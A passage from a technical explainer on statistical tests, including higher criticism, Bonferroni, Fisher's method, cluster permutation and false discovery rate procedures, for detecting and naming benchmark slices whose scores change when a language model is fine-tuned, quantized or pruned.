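The first row is nearly the Bonferroni test, with a slightly stricter cut-off. The other rows cover cases where no slice is extreme but too many have small p-values. If all ten damaged slices split exactly 24 to 4, each has a p-value of 0.00018. Bonferroni misses them, while the higher criticism score is about 9.6, twice the critical value. Real splits vary, which helps Bonferroni because one of the ten will usually be more lopsided than 24 to 4. By a rough calculation, HC\* would reject in about 95% of such benchmarks, compared with 90% for Bonferroni.

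The smallest p-values can make HC\* erratic. The score for the smallest p-value is roughly 1/√(*N*π₍₁₎), which reaches about 10 by chance one time in a hundred. This is why the 1% critical value of HC\* is 9.9, more than double its 5% value. Donoho and Jin therefore often recommend HC⁺, which skips cut-offs at or below 1/*N*. Its critical values are 3.22 at the 5% level and 3.97 at 1%. When 500 slices each shift by one standard error, the expected score at cut-offs of 5% to 10% is about 3.9, so HC⁺ would usually reject, and HC\* would reject less often.

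Both versions depend on accurate p-values far into the tail. On gene data from two types of leukaemia, Donoho and Jin obtained a higher criticism score of 6.1. Its p-value was about 0.00005 when they assumed the unchanged genes had normal z-scores, but about 0.01 when they shuffled the data to simulate the null. Both p-values are significant at the 5% level, but they differ by a factor of 200.

### Losses and gains as two frequency tables

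A version of higher criticism for counts fits benchmark flips almost exactly. *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables* (Donoho and Kipnis, 2020) compares two tables that count the same large set of categories. For instance, an analyst might count how often each word appears in two collections of text and ask whether the same person wrote both. Two writers may use only a few words at different rates, and nobody knows which ones.

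For a category with counts *x* and *y*, they use the exact binomial p-value

π(*x*, *y*) = P(|Bin(*x* + *y*, ½) − (*x* + *y*)/2| ≥ |*x* − (*x* + *y*)/2|),

and then apply higher criticism to all the p-values. If one table lists the losses in each slice and the other lists the gains, this is the two-sided exact McNemar test, and the damaged slice gets the same 0.00018 as before.

Donoho and Kipnis model the two counts as independent Poisson variables. Losses and gains from the same 100 items are slightly dependent, because an item can't be both, but their correlation is about −0.05 when each has a 5% rate. The p-value doesn't need the Poisson model, because it depends only on how the flips split between losses and gains.

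### The detection boundary

Donoho and Kipnis also work out which changes the test can detect as the number of categories grows. They let *N*^(1−β) of the *N* categories change, so a larger β means a rarer change, and measure the size of each change by *r*. On the scale of the z-scores, the shift is √(*r* log *N*) standard errors. Above a boundary value of *r*, the two error probabilities can both go to zero, and below it the test is no better than guessing. When the counts are high, the boundary for higher criticism is

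ρ(β) = 2(β − ½) for ½ ≤ β < ¾, and 2(1 − √(1 − β))² for ¾ ≤ β ≤ 1.

The second expression gives the boundary over the whole range for a test that uses only the smallest p-value. No test based on these p-values can improve on higher criticism's boundary.

If *k* of the *N* slices change, the maximum needs a shift of √(2 log *N*) − √(2 log *k*) standard errors. Higher criticism needs the same shift if *k* is below *N*^(1/4), the limit in Cai, Liu and Xia's optimality result. If *k* is between *N*^(1/4) and √*N*, higher criticism needs only √(2 log(√*N*/*k*)). With 5,000 slices, it therefore has the advantage when roughly 8 to 71 slices change. Beyond 71, the theoretical boundary for higher criticism falls to zero.

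The table gives these boundaries for 5,000 slices, and the shifts at which Bonferroni and the sum-type test each have a 50% chance of rejecting at the 5% level. All figures are in standard errors.

| Changed slices | Boundary, higher criticism | Boundary, maximum | Even chance, Bonferroni | Even chance, sum-type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 12.8 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
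| 30 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

The boundaries greatly understate the sample size needed, because they apply in the limit as the number of slices grows. If ten slices shift by 2.0 standard errors, Bonferroni rejects only about 12% of the time. The boundaries indicate which test should have more power, but with 30 changed slices the predicted gap of 0.2 standard errors is small compared with the error in the predictions.

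The last two columns are probably more useful for planning. Bonferroni and the sum-type test perform equally well at about 30 changed slices, or 0.6% of the benchmark. Bonferroni is better when fewer slices change, and much better when only ten do.

### When slices have few flips

The boundary above assumes that counts are much larger than log *N*. For 5,000 slices, log *N* is 8.5, and an unchanged slice has about five losses and five gains. Donoho and Kipnis have separate results for low counts, meaning counts much smaller than log *N*. The boundary for higher criticism then becomes

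ρ(β) = 2(1 + √2)(β − ½)

for all but the rarest changes. For *k* changed slices, this amounts to (1 + √2) log(√*N*/*k*) extra events in one of the two tables. With ten changed slices, higher criticism needs about 4.7 extra losses per slice and the smallest p-value needs about 6.2. With 30, the figures are 2.1 and 5.3. The advantage of higher criticism is larger than before, and it starts at about two changed slices instead of eight.

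The smallest p-value does badly here because of the 18-flip limit. A slice with ten losses and no gains doesn't pass the Bonferroni threshold, however many other slices show the same result. But if 25 of 5,000 slices had ten flips all in the same direction, when about ten such slices are expected by chance, the higher criticism score would be 4.9, which is enough to reject the null hypothesis.

Neither theory fits the running example. Donoho and Kipnis ran simulations with 100,000 categories, using an average count of 100 for the high case and 0.1 for the low case. The example's count of five lies between these. The low-count theory treats background flips as negligible, but five per slice is not negligible, so its figures are too optimistic. The high-count theory requires losses in each of ten changed slices to rise from 5 to about 13. The damaged slices have 24, which exceeds the requirement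 in either theory, so the choice of theory matters only for smaller changes. Donoho and Kipnis suspect that their test isn't the best possible when the expected counts are far below one, as they would be in a benchmark with tiny slices.

Low counts also affect the critical value. Donoho and Jin's figures assume p-values that can take any value between 0 and 1, but exact binomial p-values can take only certain values. Randomising the p-values fills the gaps, but Donoho and Kipnis found that this reduced power in practice, and they recommend leaving the p-values as they are. The evaluator can instead get the critical value by simulating the null, which means keeping each slice's number of flips, tossing a fair coin for each flip, and recalculating the score a few thousand times.

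### Hedging between sparse and dense changes

An evaluator who doesn't know how many slices changed can run a sum-type test and a maximum-type test together. *Asymptotic Independence of the Sum and Maximum of Dependent Random Variables* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proves that under the null the two statistics become independent as the number of variables grows, even if the variables are dependent. For example, when none of 5,000 slices has changed, the largest squared z is about 15 to 20, while the sum of all the squared z values has a standard deviation of 100, so the largest one barely affects the sum.

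If the two p-values are independent, the evaluator can reject when the smaller one is below 1 − √0.95, or about 0.0253. Halving 5% gives a threshold of 0.025, which is valid even without independence, so independence barely changes the threshold for this rule. It matters more for rules that multiply the two p-values.

Combining the tests loses little power. The combined test rejects in 85% to 90% of benchmarks when ten slices are damaged, and over 99% of the time when 500 slices are shifted by one standard error. Feng and colleagues likewise report good performance in simulations with both sparse and dense differences.

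Lee and colleagues also mention an adaptive test by Xu and colleagues, which sums the differences raised to various powers. The first power gives something like the overall average, the second gives the sum-type test, and very high powers approach the maximum. The test takes the smallest p-value across these powers and corrects for having looked at several. The first power is a useful addition for benchmarks because fine-tuning might lower nearly all scores slightly.

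### Three rules tried on language models

Kübler and colleagues face the same choice on a smaller scale when they combine six benchmarks into one decision about a compressed model. Their pooled test adds up all the losses and gains and runs a single McNemar test. Their max-drop test uses the most significant drop. The third rule is Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the one-sided p-values,

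χ² = −2 Σ log *p*ᵢ,

and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with 2*T* degrees of freedom, where *T* is the number of benchmarks. It behaves much like a sum-type test, except that improvements add almost nothing.

Kübler and colleagues simulated up to 20 tasks of 500 to 10,000 items each, with a flip rate of 10%, and made either every task or just one task worse. When every task got worse, 52% of flips were losses, a shift of about 0.9 standard errors for a task of average size. When only one did, 58% of its flips were losses, a shift of about 3.7 standard errors. These are close to the two cases for 5,000 slices, and the tests rank in the same order. The pooled test had the most power when every task changed, max drop had the most when one did, and Fisher's method fell between them in both cases.

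The three rules also disagree on some real models.

| Version | Pooled p-value | Max-drop p-value | Fisher p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 8-bit weights | 0.21 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, 8-bit attention and cache | 0.025 | 0.046 | 0.076 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pruned | 10⁻¹⁹ | below 0.001 | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ |

The first row looks like a sparse difference. The model had 577 losses and 549 gains over all six benchmarks, which is unremarkable, but 17 losses and only 4 gains on one set of 1,192 graduate-level science questions. This imbalance could still be chance, because Kübler and colleagues tested 17 model versions in total. In the third row, pruning lowered the score on competition maths from 19.0% to 12.7% but raised the score on a reasoning benchmark from 38.5% to 46.6%. These changes partly cancel in the pooled test but not in Fisher's method.

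Kübler and colleagues count a model as degraded if any of the three p-values is below 5%. This rule's false-alarm rate can be as high as 15%, although it was lower in their simulations because the three tests overlap. An evaluator who needs to keep the rate at or below 5% can use a cut-off of 1.67% for each test, and the 8-bit weights in the first row would still count as degraded.

Fisher's method needs adjusting for use on thousands of small slices. Kübler and colleagues found that it became slightly too conservative as the number of tasks grew, because p-values from coin tosses are a little too large on average. The effect was minor because their tasks had hundreds of flips. In a slice with ten flips, −2 log *p* averages about 1.5 under the null, instead of the 2 that the chi-squared distribution assumes. Over 5,000 slices, the total is then about 7,500, with a standard deviation of less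 than 150, while the 5% cut-off is about 10,230, so the test would practically never reject. Simulating the null with coin tosses, as the max-drop test already does, corrects this. The ten damaged slices then raise the total by about 1.5 standard deviations, much the same as for the sum of squares.

The pooled test gives the same result however the evaluator divides the items into slices, but the results of max drop, Fisher's method, the sum of squares and higher criticism depend on the division. An evaluator who tries several ways of slicing a benchmark and reports the most significant result is therefore running extra tests, and none of the cut-offs above account for them.

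## What correlation between slices does to error rates

The calculations so far treated the 5,000 slices as independent. Real slices often share items, passages or judges, so their random errors can be correlated. When this happens across many slices, some global tests keep their error rates, but others reject several times as often as they should.

### Why slices move together

The easiest cause to measure is an item with several tags. A question about the half-life of a drug may count towards both a chemistry slice and a medicine slice, so one flip changes both scores. If each flip is a fair coin toss, the covariance between the two slices' net losses is just the number of flips they share. The correlation between their z-scores is therefore

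(shared flips) / √(*d*₁*d*₂),

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the slices' total flips. Two slices with ten flips each, three of them shared, have a correlation of 0.3. The evaluator can read this off the data.

Different items can also flip together if they come from the same passage or template. Suppose 100 documents each supply one question to a slice about dates and one to a slice about names. If the score differences on two questions from the same document have correlation ρ, the mean score differences on the two slices also have correlation ρ. If ten documents instead each supply ten questions to each slice, the correlation between the slices rises to 10ρ/(1 + 9ρ), which is 0.71 when ρ is 0.2.

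To estimate this correlation, an evaluator can extend Miller's clustered standard error to pairs of slices. For each passage, the evaluator sums the centred score differences within each slice and multiplies the two sums. Adding these products across passages and dividing by the product of the slice sizes gives an estimate of the covariance. The estimate for a single pair is noisy, so it helps to average over many pairs with the same structure. A mixed model is the usual alternative, but it can fail without warning. In simulations, Mandujano Reyes found that fitting one to weakly clustered right-or-wrong data could give a cluster variance of exactly zero, which hides the clustering.

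Judge errors and training-run variation can move every slice at once. If a judge favours long answers and fine-tuning has made the answers longer, scores will rise in slices that have nothing else in common. A training run can also end up slightly better or worse across the board because of its random seed. Measuring these effects takes repeats, meaning several judges for the same answers or several training runs of the same recipe. A handful of repeats can't determine 12.5 million pairwise correlations, but they can give a rough average. If *N* standardised slice scores have an average correlation of ρ̄, the variance of their mean is

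(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ̄)/*N*.

For 5,000 independent slices, the mean has a standard deviation of 0.014. With an average correlation of 0.1 it is 0.32, and even five or ten runs would make the difference obvious. (Positive and negative correlations can cancel in this average, so a low value doesn't prove independence.)

If a lucky training seed raises scores on many slices at once, the shift is a real difference between two fixed checkpoints, and a test comparing them should detect it. The shift is noise only when the claim is about the training recipe. A judge's tendency to favor one model is a bias in either case.

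### Bonferroni keeps its guarantee

The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. The Bonferroni test relies only on this rule, called the union bound. With 5,000 tests at a cut-off of 0.00001 each, the probability of any false positive is at most 5%, however the tests are correlated.

Positive correlation between slices makes the test conservative because false alarms tend to occur together, so more benchmarks have none. The effect is small unless the correlation is high. If the z-scores are normal and every pair has the same correlation, the true false-alarm rate is 4.9% at a correlation of zero, about 4.6% at 0.1 and about 1.5% at 0.5. If all 5,000 slices were copies of one another, the rate would be 0.001%.

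Mandujano Reyes saw the same pattern on a smaller scale, in simulated comparisons of four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Each of the six pairwise tests had a 5% false alarm rate. Independent tests would have produced at least one false alarm in 26.5% of the data sets, but these tests did so in 19.2%, because pairs that share a model also share some noise. The Bonferroni correction reduced this to 4.2%.

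### 5,000 z-scores with a correlation of 0.1

Tests that count or add up evidence over all slices don't have this protection, because their cut-offs depend on how much the total varies by chance. Suppose no slice has changed, but every pair of z-scores has a correlation of 0.1. A random shift common to all slices, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point, would be enough to cause that correlation.

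On average, 250 slices still have a |z| above 1.96, since correlation doesn't affect the chance for any one slice. The variance of the count is

*Np*(1 − *p*) + *N*(*N* − 1)[P(both) − *p*²],

where *p* is 0.05 and P(both) is the probability that two given slices both exceed 1.96. The first term is 237.5, and its square root is the standard deviation of 15 that applies to independent slices. The bracket is approximately 2*t*²φ(*t*)²ρ², where *t* is the cut-off and φ is the standard normal density. Here that is only 0.00026, because two slices exceed the cut-off together 0.276% of the time instead of 0.25%. But there are 25 million ordered pairs, so the second term comes to about 6,560. The variance is then about 6,800 and the standard deviation about 82.

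Higher criticism calibrated for independence still divides the excess by 15, its standard deviation when slices are independent, so the score at this cut-off has a standard deviation of 5.4 instead of 1. When nothing has changed, that score exceeds 3.22, the 5% critical value of HC⁺, in about 17% of benchmarks. The false-positive rate of the full test is at least that high, because higher criticism takes the largest score across all cut-offs.

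The calculation for the sum of squares is simpler. Two squared z-scores have a covariance of 2ρ², so the variance of the sum is

2*N* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)ρ² = 10,000 + 499,900,

and the standard deviation rises from 100 to about 714. A sum-type test with a nominal error rate of 5% would have a false alarm about 25% of the time.

| Correlation between every pair | Standard deviation of the count beyond 1.96 | Standard deviation of the sum of squares | Standard deviation of the sum of z-scores |
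|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 100 | 71 |
| 0.01 | 17 | 122 | 505 |
| 0.05 | 43 | 367 | 1,120 |
| 0.1 | 82 | 714 | 1,583 |

The last column is for a test on the overall average, which is by far the most sensitive to a shared shift. The variance of its statistic grows with ρ, while the variances of the others grow with ρ². A correlation of 0.01 barely affects the sum of squares but makes the spread of the sum of z-scores seven times as wide. At a correlation of 0.1, a nominal 5% test on the average would reject in 93% of benchmarks with no real change.

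Correlation also skews the count of slices beyond 1.96 to the right. With a correlation of 0.1, half of the unchanged benchmarks have fewer than about 220 such slices, and one in twenty has more than about 410. An evaluator who sees 410 when 250 are expected by chance could easily conclude that fine-tuning had changed dozens of slices.

Correlation between slices has much less effect on the number of false alarms when the cut-off is strict. At a p-value cut-off of 0.0002, an evaluator expects one false alarm, and a correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation of that number only from 1.0 to 1.5. This helps in finding sparse differences, because large changes in a few slices show up at strict cut-offs.

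When the correlations differ between pairs, the average squared correlation replaces ρ² in the sum-of-squares formula. If each slice shares a fifth of its items with each of four others, the standard deviation of the sum of squares rises by only 8%. If the slices instead form 100 groups of 50, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each group, it rises from 100 to 364. Large families of related slices are therefore a much bigger problem than a few overlapping tags.

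This agrees with the theory of higher criticism that Hall and Jin (2008) developed in *Properties of higher criticism under strong dependence*. Correlation only between near neighbours has no first-order effect on the test's performance. Under strong dependence, higher criticism behaves as if the data were split into a few very large blocks and only one value from each were kept. Hall and Jin found that tests based on the maximum, or on differences between the values, can do better in that case.

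### The mxPBF and its simulated covariance

The mxPBF takes a maximum, so it shares much of Bonferroni's robustness. The proof that it converges to zero under the global null, in Lee and colleagues' preprint, considers two kinds of bad luck in each coordinate. The variation within the groups may be unusually small, or the gap between the group averages unusually large. For a constant *C* slightly above 1, the probabilities of all these events over all coordinates add up to at most

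2(*n* ∨ *p*)^(1−*C*),

which tends to zero as the data grow. This is the union bound again, so the proof works for any correlation between coordinates.

With *C* = 1.1 and 5,000 coordinates, the bound is 0.85, which is far too weak to give an error rate in practice. The error rate at a fixed threshold depends on α instead. In the earlier example with α = 2.01 and a threshold of 10, the union bound limits it to about 2%, whatever the dependence between coordinates. At the threshold of 1 that Lee and colleagues marked on the preprint's plots, the rate would be about 18% if the coordinates were independent.

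Tuning α by simulation can recover some of the power lost with Bonferroni. For example, if every pair of slices has a correlation of 0.5 in the simulated data, the 5% cut-off for the largest |*z*| falls from 4.4 to about 4.1. But the simulation relies on a poorly estimated covariance matrix.

When the pooled covariance matrix is singular, Lee and colleagues add 0.13 to every variance, which shrinks the correlations by an amount that depends on the units of the scores. The effect is modest for variances near 1. But if an evaluator records slice scores as fractions between 0 and 1, and the scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, the variance is 0.0004 and adding 0.13 reduces every correlation to 0.3% of its estimated value. The same scores in percentage points have a variance of 4, and the correlations hardly change. An evaluator should therefore standardise the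 slice scores before using this procedure.

The maximum test still controls false positives if the simulation wrongly removes correlations, because the largest |*z*| among jointly normal z-scores is most likely to exceed a given cut-off when the scores are independent. Wrongly adding correlations can make the simulated cut-off too low and produce too many false positives. These spurious correlations are small with 200 observations, but they are typically about 0.24 with only twenty training runs, so the Bonferroni cut-off seems safer there.

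If the same simulation were used to calibrate a sum-type test, the test would almost never detect anything. With 200 observations, estimation error adds about 1/198 to the average squared correlation. Over 25 million ordered pairs, this raises the simulated standard deviation of the sum of squares from 100 to about 510, even if the slices are independent.

### Swapping the two models' labels

An evaluator comparing two checkpoints on one benchmark can avoid estimating correlations by changing how the permutation test for fractional scores swaps the two models' labels. The test normally swaps them one item at a time, but swapping them together for all items in a related group preserves the correlation between those items' score differences.

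1. Put items that share a passage or template into one cluster. An item with several tags is still a single item.
2. Toss a coin for each cluster. On heads, swap the two models' results on all its items, so that losses become gains in every slice where those items count.
3. Recalculate all the slice scores and the global statistic, such as the largest |*z*|, the sum of squares or the higher criticism score.
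4. Repeat this a few thousand times, and calculate the p-value as in the item-by-item test.

Dividing each slice's net loss by √(Σ *s*²), where *s* is a passage's net loss in that slice, is better than dividing by the square root of the number of flips, because with the latter the slices with the strongest clustering will dominate the maximum. A few thousand repetitions are enough because the test produces one p-value, which only has to fall below 5%.

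The simulation must toss one coin per cluster and apply the result across all slices. Separate tosses in each slice would treat the slices as independent, the same assumption Donoho and Kipnis made about categories when they derived higher criticism for frequency tables. Donoho and Jin's gene example has a similar weakness, because they shuffled the leukaemia data separately for each gene, which destroyed the correlations between genes. Reassigning whole patients between the two groups would have kept those correlations.

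Swapping requires the list of score differences within a cluster to be exactly as likely as the same list with all its signs reversed. This is a stronger condition than equal average performance. Suppose the fine-tuned model loses eight items on one in every five passages and gains two on each of the others. Its average change is zero, but the swapped data would contain passages with eight gains, which never occur in the real data. This matters little with many passages per slice, because swapping keeps the right variance, but it could distort the error rate with only ten.

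Swapping clusters also cannot account for a judge's bias or a lucky seed, because these shift all the clusters in the same direction. For a claim about training recipes, the evaluator should swap the labels of whole training runs. Ten runs of each recipe allow 184,756 arrangements, all of which preserve the correlations between the 5,000 slices. The null hypothesis is then that the two recipes produce the same distribution of results, so the test could reject because one recipe's results vary more, even if the averages are equal.

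### Adjusting the null distribution

Another approach is to estimate what the unchanged slices look like and judge the rest against them. The statistician Bradley Efron calls this an empirical null. Donoho and Jin use a simple version for their gene data. They subtract the mean of all the z-scores from each score, divide by the standard deviation of all the z-scores, and calculate p-values from the standardised scores as usual.

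Standardising the z-scores works well against a shift common to all slices. In the example with a correlation of 0.1, a shift two standard deviations above its average moves the centre of the z-scores to 0.63 and narrows their spread to 0.95. About 420 slices then exceed 1.96, and standardising brings the number back to about 250. Ten damaged slices barely affect the standardisation, because they widen the overall spread by only about 1.4%.

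If fine-tuning really lowers every slice by the same amount, standardising removes this dense difference. It also makes a sum-type test impossible, because the squares of scores standardised this way always add up to the same total. An evaluator who wants to use that test has to estimate the spread from the middle of the histogram, for example from the quartiles.

A wide histogram can come from many real changes as well as from correlation. In simulated gene data, *Sources of variation in false discovery rate estimation* examined Efron's measure of how much correlation widens or narrows the distribution. Larger blocks of correlated genes made this measure more variable but barely affected its average, which rose sharply when more genes truly differed. If many slices have really changed, an empirical null can therefore widen to include those changes, which is less of a risk when only 0.2%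 of the slices have changed.

Generalised higher criticism keeps the z-scores as they are and corrects the denominator. *N* scores are expected to include 2*N*(1 − Φ(*t*)) with a |*z*| of at least *t*. The statistic, as *An Omnibus Test for Detecting Multiple Phenotype Associations* presents it, is

GHC = max over *t* ≥ *t*₀ of [*S*(*t*) − 2*N*(1 − Φ(*t*))] / √(Var *S*(*t*)),

where *S*(*t*) is the observed number. The variance comes from the estimated correlation matrix, through the same kind of pairwise calculation that gave 82 instead of 15. The test has an analytical p-value, so it doesn't need simulation.

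With a correlation of 0.1, this correction reduces the score sharply at loose cut-offs but only slightly at strict ones. If ten damaged slices all split 24 to 4, ordinary higher criticism gives a score of 9.6, and the corrected score is about 6.6. Allowing for the correlation weakens the sum-of-squares test much more, reducing its power against the same ten slices from about 40% to 6%.

*Set-Based Tests for Genetic Association Using the Generalized Berk-Jones Statistic* (2017) develops a closely related statistic for groups of genetic variants. The original Berk–Jones statistic, which Donoho and Jin describe as similar to higher criticism, compares observed and expected proportions using a binomial likelihood ratio instead of a normal approximation. This should help at strict cut-offs, where about one false alarm is expected and the number of false alarms is far from normally distributed.

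The Cauchy combination test needs no correlation matrix. It averages a transformed version of the p-values,

*T* = (1/*N*) Σ tan((½ − *p*ⱼ)π),

and rejects at the 5% level when *T* exceeds 6.31. Under the slice null, each term has a Cauchy distribution, with tails so heavy that one or two terms usually account for an extreme average. Correlation between the terms then makes little difference to how often extremes occur. The approximation is best at strict significance levels.

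In practice, the test is close to Bonferroni. A single p-value of 0.00001 among 5,000 contributes 6.4 to the statistic, enough to reject if the other terms cancel. Ten slices that split 24 to 4 contribute 3.5 in total, more than half the cut-off, whereas under Bonferroni ten such slices count no more than one.

Exact p-values for flips break the formula, though. A slice with five losses and five gains has a two-sided p-value of 1, which the tangent turns into minus infinity. About a quarter of unchanged slices with ten flips split this way. The evaluator can instead use mid-p-values, which count only half the probability of the observed split and give 0.88 here. The evaluator would be wise to check the resulting error rate by swapping labels.

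### When correlation raises power

Correlation can also make a change easier to detect, although these adjustments mostly treat it as a nuisance. Suppose two slices have z-scores with a correlation of 0.5, and only the first has changed, by τ standard errors. Because the slices share noise, subtracting half of the second score from the first removes a quarter of the variance and none of the change. The standardized shift therefore grows to τ/√(1 − 0.25), or 1.15τ. If both slices have changed by τ, correlation makes the change harder to detect, because the best combination of their scores has a shift of only 1.15τ, compared with 1.41τ if they were independent.

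Sparse differences resemble the first case, because most of a damaged slice's neighbours are unchanged. *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise* (Hall and Jin, 2010) concludes from this that sparse differences are hardest to detect when the noise is independent. Its method takes a known correlation matrix Σ and finds a triangular matrix *U* for which *U*Σ*U*ᵀ is the identity. Multiplying the z-scores by *U* makes their noise independent. It also makes an isolated change larger relative to the noise, but spreads part of it over nearby scores.

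Hall and Jin then recombine the pieces with another multiplication. They keep only the *b* entries nearest the diagonal in each row of *U*, rescale the columns and multiply by the transpose. This makes nearby scores correlated again, so after applying higher criticism they divide the resulting statistic by √(2*b* − 1). The cut-off in their theorem is (log *N*)², or about 73 for 5,000 slices, so they suggest finding a more practical one by simulation.

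The gain depends on the diagonal of Σ⁻¹. If each score has a correlation of 0.4 with each of its two neighbours and none with the rest, the diagonal entries are about 1.67. The method can then detect isolated changes about 23% smaller than it could with independent noise.

This method doesn't fit benchmarks very well. Its theory relies on correlations that weaken with distance along a sequence, as in a time series, and slices have no natural order. The method also needs an accurate estimate of Σ. Hall and Jin calculate that the estimation error becomes negligible only with somewhat more past measurements of the noise than there are scores, which for 5,000 slices would mean more than 5,000 repeated measurements. They point out that the same difficulty limits the method's use in genomics, although correlations there are often low enough to ignore.

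Overlapping tags are an exception, since the number of shared flips gives those correlations exactly. But shared items carry real damage as well as noise. If fine-tuning breaks 20 items that count towards both chemistry and medicine, subtracting one slice's score from the other's removes some of the evidence. A sum-type test may work better here, because it more easily detects damage that spreads through shared items to many slices. Similarly, the genetic study of the Berk–Jones statistic notes that tests suited to dense signals lose power when a few real signals have no correlation with the other variants.

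Cai, Liu and Xia's maximum-type test also removes shared noise, using an estimate of the precision matrix, Ω = Σ⁻¹. For scores with unit variance, multiplying by Ω and standardising enlarges an isolated change by a factor of √ωⱼⱼ, where 1/ωⱼⱼ is the share of slice *j*'s variance that the other slices can't predict. With a common correlation of 0.1, the change in the damaged slice grows from 3.8 to 4.0 standard errors. Subtracting the average z-score from every slice gives almost the same gain without estimating a matrix.

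According to Lee and colleagues, the test's theory requires the eigenvalues of Ω to stay within fixed limits, which rules out a shift common to all slices. With 5,000 slices and a common correlation of 0.1, for example, the largest eigenvalue of Σ is about 500. Most entries of Ω must also be close to zero, and the exact condition is stated by comparing their size with √*n*/(log *p*)³. For 5,000 standardised slices, the condition could hold comfortably only with far more than 380,000 observations.

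Violating these assumptions can affect the false alarm rate as well as power. In the preprint by Lee and colleagues, the version of the test that did well with a dense precision matrix also produced too many false alarms in that setting at its nominal 5% level.

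## Naming the slices that changed

Rejecting the global null often leaves open which slices changed. If all ten damaged slices in the running example split 24 to 4, higher criticism rejects comfortably even though no single slice passes the Bonferroni cut-off. The evidence comes from the ten small p-values together, so the rejection doesn't justify listing any particular slice as changed. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, also distinguish a global test from a procedure for naming individual effects.

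Among 5,000 slices, even the largest Bayes factor can be weak evidence that a slice changed. Suppose an evaluator expects about ten slices to have changed. The prior odds that any one slice changed are then 10 to 4,990. A Bayes factor of 452 raises them to about 0.9 to 1, so the slice is still slightly more likely to be unchanged.

A slice can go on the list only if its own evidence passes a cut-off that allows for all 5,000 tests. Bonferroni provides such a cut-off, and so does the tuned mxPBF if its simulation gets the noise right. Any slice whose own Bayes factor exceeds the mxPBF threshold can then be listed. Sum-type tests and higher criticism don't provide such a cut-off.

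### Four procedures

Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 5% divided by 5,000, the next with 5% divided by 4,999, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its cut-off. Suppose *m*₀ slices are unchanged. When the method reaches the first unchanged slice, at least *m*₀ slices remain, so the cut-off is at most 5% divided by *m*₀. By the union bound, the chance that any unchanged slice has a p-value that small is at most 5%, however the p-values are correlated.

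With thousands of slices, Holm's method barely improves on Bonferroni, since naming ten slices as changed loosens the cut-off for the next by only 0.2%. The two methods can also agree in small problems. When Mandujano Reyes compared six models in pairs, five of the 15 differences were significant before correction, and three remained significant under either method.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate instead. For *N* slices and a chosen level *q*, it finds the largest *k* for which

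*p*₍ₖ₎ ≤ *kq*/*N*,

where *p*₍ₖ₎ is the *k*-th smallest p-value, and names the *k* slices with the smallest p-values. A cut-off of *t* lets through at most about *Nt* unchanged slices by chance, so if *k* slices pass, the estimated share of false alarms is *Nt*/*k*. The procedure uses the loosest cut-off that keeps this estimate at or below *q*. Each real change it finds makes the next one easier to name.

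For independent tests, the false discovery rate is at most *q*. Benjamini and Yekutieli extended this guarantee to a form of positive dependence in which, roughly, a higher score in an unchanged slice never makes high scores elsewhere less likely. One-sided tests with normal scores meet this condition if every unchanged slice has a correlation of zero or more with every other slice. Shared items tend to produce such correlations. Two-sided tests generally don't meet the condition.

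For any other dependence, Benjamini and Yekutieli divide *q* by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*. For 5,000 slices this sum is about 9.1, so a 5% level becomes 0.55%.

*False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) gives the e-value version. This procedure finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th largest e-value is at least *N*/(*kq*), and names the top *k* slices. If the list has *R* slices, each false alarm adds 1/*R* to the false share. Its e-value *e* is at least *N*/(*qR*), so 1/*R* is at most *qe*/*N*. An unchanged slice's e-value averages at most 1, so adding up over all unchanged slices gives an expected false share of at most *q*. This holds under any correlation between slices, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

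| Procedure, at 5% | Error rate controlled | Dependence allowed | Cut-off for naming ten of 5,000 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holm | Family-wise error rate | Any | p-value of 0.00001 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | False discovery rate | None, or positive | p-value of 0.0001 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | False discovery rate | Any | p-value of 0.000011 |
| e-value version | False discovery rate | Any | e-value of 10,000 |

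The Benjamini–Yekutieli cut-off grows by 0.0000011 with each slice named, so it is stricter than Bonferroni's until the list reaches ten slices. Any Benjamini–Yekutieli list with fewer than ten slices is contained in the Bonferroni list, which has the stronger guarantee, so there is little reason to use Benjamini–Yekutieli for a difference this sparse.

### Ten slices just above the threshold

If the ten damaged slices all split 24 to 4, each has a p-value of 0.00018. The tenth Benjamini–Hochberg threshold at the 5% level is 0.05 × 10/5,000, or 0.0001, so the procedure identifies none of them. They would all pass only if there were at least 18 such slices. At the 10% level, the tenth threshold is 0.0002, and the procedure identifies all ten. Both levels are common, so the evaluator has to choose one before seeing the p-values.

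A few more items per slice would also be enough to identify all ten damaged slices. One extra loss in each damaged slice gives a p-value of 0.000104, just above the threshold. At the same rates, about 108 items per slice would produce a split of 26 to 4, which gives a p-value of 0.00006, and all ten slices pass at the 5% level. Holm's method would need about 133 items per slice.

The e-value version needs slightly more, about 138. The factor of 452 is far below the required 10,000. Under Wang and Ramdas's method, the evaluator can multiply e-values by a boosting factor when their null distribution is known, as it is for coin tosses. For 28 flips at the 5% level, a boosting factor of 2.5 is valid, but it raises 452 to only 1,130.

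Real splits vary around 24 to 4, so the tests usually identify only some of the changed slices. In a rough calculation with 100 items per slice, Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% identifies about four of the ten slices on average, and Holm's method identifies about two.

### The average and the actual share of false alarms

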